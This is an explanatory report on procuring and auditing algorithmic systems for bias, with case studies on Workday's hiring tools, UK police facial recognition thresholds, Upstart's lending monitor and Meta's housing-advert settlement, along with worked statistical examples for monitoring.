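The guide requires evidence of bias testing across groups where relevant, and calls for the agency to choose suitable fairness measures. It has no separate item on the data the vendor used to build the system. A buyer can use the GovAI questions to ask about that data and attach the answers to the contract, so that the vendor is liable for false answers.

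A right to refuse updates may be hard to use with online software, because the vendor may run only one version for all its customers. In that case, the buyer should have the right to switch off the feature, or to end the contract without penalty if it can't accept the new version.

The vendor should be responsible for repairs because a buyer usually can't change the model. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways a buyer could try to make a model's results fairer without changing the model. They used 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario and a model that predicted which students would succeed, so that advisers could help the others.

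The methods moved mistakes from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps. Two favoured groups that already had an advantage, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. The study simulated a vendor's restrictions at a single college, so other methods or data might give better results. Even so, a buyer shouldn't sign a contract assuming it can correct a biased score later.

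### Monitoring after the purchase

The GovAI handbook requires a new FactSheet whenever an update materially changes the answers. It also suggests a regular report on each system, covering measures such as accuracy, effectiveness and cost. A buyer of the CV tool should add selection rates by group, because overall accuracy can stay the same while one group's results get worse.

A formal test every month would raise the risk of false alarms. The buyer could instead check the monthly counts for sudden changes, particularly after an update, and save the formal test for the yearly review.

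The buyer should go back to the questions it asked about the vendor's review if it raises the cut-off, starts hiring in another country or lets the tool reject people automatically.

### Who answers for bias: Mobley v. Workday

If a rejected applicant complains, the employer may say it relied on the vendor's review, and the vendor may say the employer made the decision. A closely watched American lawsuit is testing how far a vendor can also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and got none of them. He says one rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

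In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Federal discrimination law covers agents, and employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring. Lin had to accept Mobley's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling doesn't show that the software discriminated.

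In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and the court later included people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive reports that Workday argued federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. The court allowed the claims, and in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

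By September 2026 the plaintiffs were asking to bring a class action (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. The court hasn't yet decided whether the tools were biased or whether Workday is liable.

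An employer should therefore expect to be held responsible for its own hiring decisions, and the vendor may also be held responsible for them. A favourable review may help either company as evidence, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to the reviewer or to the other company. Even if the vendor has promised to compensate the employer, an applicant can still sue the employer. The employer can then claim the money from the vendor, but that claim is worth little if the vendor can't pay.

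In an order of 29 May 2026, the court held that legal privilege protected the bias-testing data the plaintiffs had requested from Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by telling the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. A buyer that reads such a statement should ask whether there is a report it can see. If all the testing was for the vendor's lawyers, the buyer will need a separate review.

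The court also found that the plaintiffs hadn't shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that customers own their content under Workday's subscription agreement. An employer may therefore hold the only usable record of how a tool treated its applicants. For each application, the employer should log the tool's version, which features were on, the score and whether a recruiter saw it. Without that log, the employer may struggle to show that the tool played no part in a rejection.

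### Why buyers often don't use this evidence

Many purchases go through without anyone scoring a review. McConvey and colleagues cite research on low-cost purchases, subscriptions and donations that bypass the usual checks. The CV tool could reject as many people during a free trial as under an expensive contract, so a company should base its checks on what a tool does, regardless of its price.

Buyers also lack guidance and expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Buying AI* (2024) reviewed 16 documents that local governments in England could use when buying AI. It found little practical advice on asking suppliers for data to test, so an official could follow the guidance and still not know which figures to request. It also found no clear structures for holding suppliers accountable. The documents used 14 different terms related to fairness, some without a good definition.

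Even a skilled buyer may not get the information it asks for. Barcelona's employment agency didn't have access to its vendor's matching logic. Kuehnert and colleagues cite earlier research on records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that governments consistently lacked basic information, such as what data their systems were trained on. If a small employer asks a large vendor to change its standard contract, the vendor may refuse.

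Buyers can gain some bargaining power by acting together. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 public-sector members, and a group of employers could similarly agree on one set of questions and share the cost of a review. A company buying alone should focus on terms the vendor can easily grant, such as a test account, exportable records and the right to switch off scoring. If the vendor refuses even these, the company can still buy the recruitment software and leave the scoring feature off.

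## Using a review to change or withdraw a product

Suppose the company buys the CV tool, and the first yearly review finds that the tool recommended 300 of 1,000 men and 88 of 400 women for warehouse jobs. Only the vendor can change the model, but the company can move the cut-off, limit what recruiters use the score for, or switch the tool off the same day.

### The decisions open to a product team

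| Decision | Finding that supports it | Likely cost | Legal risk | Repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the gap, with reasons | It comes from a real job requirement, and nobody found an equally good alternative | No loss of accuracy, but the gap stays | A court may reject the reasons | Check each year that the score still predicts good work in every group |
| Change the data | Missing groups, biased labels or faulty cleaning | Accuracy against the old label may fall | Collecting group data may breach privacy law | Compare outputs with an independent measure |
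| Retrain the model | A variable or objective causes the gap | Often small, but the vendor must measure it | Choosing a version for its effect on one group may bring a claim of deliberate discrimination | Run both versions on fresh applications |
| Move the threshold | The gap is much smaller at another setting | More missed cases or more false alarms | Separate thresholds for each group may be illegal | Measure errors for every group at the new setting |
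| Restrict the use | The fault affects only some jobs or inputs | Users lose the tool there | The people it no longer covers may get worse treatment | Search the logs for banned uses |
| Add human checks | People can recognise the errors | Staff time, and some correct results overruled | The company stays liable if checkers approve everything | Plant known errors and count how many the checkers catch |
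| Replace the model | Repairs failed, and a tested alternative exists | The new model may have new faults | Claims about past decisions remain | Give both models the same test, then run a trial in real use |
| Withdraw it | Serious harm with no quick repair | Everything the tool did well | Contract penalties, and claims about past decisions | Measure the same gaps in whatever process takes over |

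A team can combine these options. For example, the employer might immediately stop using the score to reject people while the vendor spends three months retraining the model.

Thresholds are the quickest thing to change, but lowering the cut-off for everyone may not help much, as the earlier bell-curve example showed. Setting a lower cut-off only for women would close the gap. However, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and a CV score probably counts as a test.

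The repeat test needs as much care as the first one. Suppose the vendor removes the career-break variable, and the next year the tool recommends 112 of 400 women instead of 88, while the men's rate stays at 30%. The impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.93. But a rise that large in the women's rate would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and the new applicants may simply have been better qualified.

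Running one set of applications through both versions gives a clearer answer. If 30 women pass only under the new version and six pass only under the old one, the net gain is again 24. McNemar's test gives 24²/36, or 16, and a value at least that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 trials. The vendor shouldn't have seen these applications while making the repair. The reviewer should also check the other groups, because a repair for women could make results worse for older men.

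### Face searches by British police

British police try to identify suspects by comparing a still image, often from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns photographs that score above a similarity threshold, and trained staff look through them. A false match can turn someone in the database into a suspect.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 images. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for 3,914. The false-match columns show how often a search for an absent volunteer returned somebody else, by the volunteer's group.

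| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At the 0.80 setting, the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, so nearly all the false matches for Black people involved women. The strictest setting removed false matches but missed more true ones, and how many it missed varied by race. It found 97.9% of Asian people, 91.3% of White people and 86.9% of Black people.

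Some accounts say that false matches were 100 times as common for Asian people as for White people. That multiple is very imprecise because the standard error of the White rate at 0.80 is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if only one White volunteer had been falsely matched. But the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Real searches probably produce more errors than the test did, because the images are often worse and the database is about 100 times as large.

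The policing minister, Jones (2026), said in a parliamentary answer, *Police*, that the Home Office saw the first findings in March 2024. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias that September and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. DESIblitz quotes the police lead for the database as saying the chiefs reversed it to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

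The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because nobody has reported how many of the missing matches were correct. The police could have rerun a few hundred solved cases at both thresholds and counted how often each threshold returned the offender.

The public learned of the findings in December 2025. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it earlier. The Home Office and police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the system found the right person over 99% of the time at the police's setting. That rate fits a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table, where the differences between groups were large.

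### The replacement and the human checks

The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of the new one on the same volunteers' photographs. At thresholds between 3052 and 3981 (Idemia's scale differs from Cognitec's), the new algorithm found the right person every time and made no false matches, so there were no differences between groups.

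Differences appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian people and 92.5% of Black people. At a threshold of 2010, the false-match rate was 8.2% for people in their twenties and 2.8% for those over 41. The replacement could therefore still be biased if the police choose a poor setting. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in its letter *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether the police would have to stay within the unbiased settings. A few days later, Jones told Parliament that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it.

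The new system is also late. In December 2025 the Home Office expected it to be operating in 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, says forces can introduce it from 2027. Upgrading the existing software may have been a quicker fix. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police were using version 5.5 when 5.9 was available, and Cognitec said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. Testing version 5.9 on the same photographs would have shown whether that was true.

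In the meantime, the Home Office has relied on staff to catch false matches. The police inspectorate published its findings on these checks in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the inspectorate's figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. This leaves staff with many faces to check and suggests that the police have not returned to the stricter threshold.

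### Upstart's lending model

Upstart is a US company whose machine-learning model assesses loan applicants. In 2020 two campaign groups raised concerns that its use of educational information could disadvantage communities of colour. One of the groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), published an agreement that made the law firm Relman Colfax an independent monitor. The law firm had to test for adverse impact and, if it found any, look for a less discriminatory model that predicted equally well.

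The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) reported that by November 2021 the monitor had found no significant differences in the prices offered to different groups. But Black applicants were less likely to be approved than non-Hispanic White applicants, and the gap was statistically significant. The monitor found no variables acting as close proxies for protected groups, so removing a variable was not an obvious fix.

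The monitor then searched for other versions of the model and found one that would probably have been workable and reduced the gap. According to Relman Colfax's page about the case, Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished the analysis, so the monitor could only recommend that Upstart repeat the search on the new model and later ones. A contract can prevent this problem by requiring the vendor to give the reviewer each planned update before release, or to run the search itself every time it retrains the model.

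The two sides never agreed on how accurate an alternative model had to be. The monitor wanted to allow for uncertainty about how any model will perform. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the monitor's warning against rejecting every alternative that doesn't exactly match the existing model on a chosen measure.

Suppose 5.0% of the loans approved by the current model would default, compared with 5.1% for the alternative, and the margin of error on the difference is 0.3 points. The monitor could reasonably call the two models comparable. The lender could reply that 5.1% is the best estimate, and that on $1 billion of loans the difference is another $1 million in default. They could avoid this dispute by agreeing on a tolerance before the search for alternatives. One possible tolerance is how much the model's accuracy already varies when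 the lender retrains it on a different sample.

When the monitoring ended in March 2024, Upstart announced that it had adopted nearly all the recommendations and improved its fair lending programme. It rejected the monitor's approach to alternative models because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. It proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the approval gaps, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The final announcement therefore doesn't show whether Black applicants' chances of approval improved.

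### Meta's housing advertisements

Advertisers on Meta's platforms choose an audience, and Meta's software decides which people in that audience see the advert. In a 2022 lawsuit, the US Justice Department alleged that the software introduced bias at this second step. The people who saw a housing advert could differ by sex and estimated ethnicity from those eligible to see it.

The settlement required Meta to develop a new system to reduce these differences. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets that Meta had to meet in stages. Meta and the department chose the consulting firm Guidehouse to check the results, and a court had the final say in any dispute, as Marketing Dive reports.

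Meta and Guidehouse measured the difference for each advert with Earth Mover's Distance, the share of one distribution that would have to move to match the other. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but get 58% of the views, the variance is 8%. That advert would count towards a target for variances of 10% or less, but not towards one for 5% or less.

Every four months, Meta reported the share of adverts within each variance limit, and Guidehouse checked the figures. Separate targets applied to adverts with at least 300 views and to those with more than 1,000. In one report, 81.3% of adverts had a variance of 10% or less for estimated ethnicity, and 58.8% had a variance of 5% or less. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's.

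Guidehouse did not have detailed delivery records for that period, so it supplemented its analysis with synthetic data representing ten days of adverts. Synthetic data can reveal a mistake in Meta's formula, but it can't show whether Meta's records were accurate. The targets also didn't cover the advertiser's choice of audience. If a landlord targeted an audience that was 80% men, and the people Meta showed the advert to were also 80% men, the variance would be zero.

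Meta met its targets from January to April 2023, according to the first report from Guidehouse, and later reports confirmed compliance for periods up to August 2024. The settlement was due to last until June 2026. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. The page doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting the targets or still uses the system.

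### Does publishing a fault get it fixed?

| | Police face searches | Upstart | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could compel a change | The Home Office and police chiefs, but not the laboratory | The monitor could only recommend | A federal court |
| Numerical target | None made public | None that both sides accepted | Yes, in stages |
| Publication | 21 months after the first findings | Four public reports | Regular reports on a government website |
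| Result | Replacement available from 2027 | Most recommendations adopted, but not the monitor's alternative model | Targets met in the published checks |

Meta's arrangement worked best when judged by its own goals. It had a numerical target, a deadline and court oversight, and the other two cases had none of these. Three cases are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and Meta's task may also have been easier. Showing a housing advert to a different mix of people probably costs Meta little, while a lender bears the loss from a bad loan. Meta also helped negotiate its targets, so it may have agreed only to ones it expected to meet.

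IBM and Twitter changed their image software after the outside tests described earlier, which is some evidence that publicity alone can work. These examples probably make publicity look more effective than it is, because companies announce their repairs but seldom announce that they ignored a finding. IBM might also have upgraded its product anyway.

Public reports did not settle the dispute at Upstart, and New York employers can publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool. In the police case, the chiefs reversed the stricter threshold while the findings were still secret, when they had less to fear from critics. The Home Office had already bought the replacement before it published the results, so publicity can't explain the purchase. Publication did lead to questions from Parliament and the regulator. The Home Office now plans a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from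 using a technology, and says police technologies must be independently tested for bias.

Some organisations act on bias risks without being ordered to. Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people in the street, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The force did this before the regulator's audit, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The regulator made 107 recommendations to five police forces, which accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. That acceptance is weaker evidence of change than a pause, because it does not show that the forces carried out the recommendations.

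Publicity seems most likely to work when a repair is cheap and customers can go elsewhere. When a repair would take away something the user values, such as leads for the police, a reviewer should ask for a deadline, a numerical target, and someone with the power to enforce both. Naming the maker may also have little effect if customers are still running an old version.

### When to review again

A repaired product can develop new faults, so the company should decide in advance what will prompt another review. A useful example is the plan that the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, had for Upstart. Upstart had to give notice before making significant changes to its model, report on how its customers and the model's performance were changing, and test regularly for adverse impact.

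For the CV tool, four events should trigger a new review:

- **A model update.** The vendor runs the same applications through the old and new versions. If more than a few recommendations change, the reviewer repeats the full test before the employer switches.
- **A new population.** The employer starts recruiting in another country, or for a kind of job that the last review didn't cover.
- **Drift.** The gap between groups widens although nobody has changed the tool, perhaps because different people are applying. In Barcelona, the shortlisting ratio changed a lot within five years.
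- **Complaints.** Several applicants report the same problem, or one describes a specific fault, such as the tool reading a foreign date as a career break. The reviewer searches the records for other people it could have affected.

Employers need a numerical limit for drift so that staff don't argue about every month in which the gap between groups widens. Suppose 500 men and 200 women apply each month, and the selection rate is normally 30% for men and 28% for women. The standard error of the monthly gap is about 3.8 percentage points. If the employer investigates only when the gap is more than three standard errors above its usual two points, the limit is about 13 points. The gap will exceed that limit by chance about once in 60 years, but a monthly check will miss smaller changes. Combining three months of data lowers the limit to about 8.5 points.

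The company should also name one person who can switch off the score while the reviewer investigates. Otherwise the tool will probably keep rejecting people until the vendor, the lawyers and the recruitment team agree on what went wrong.
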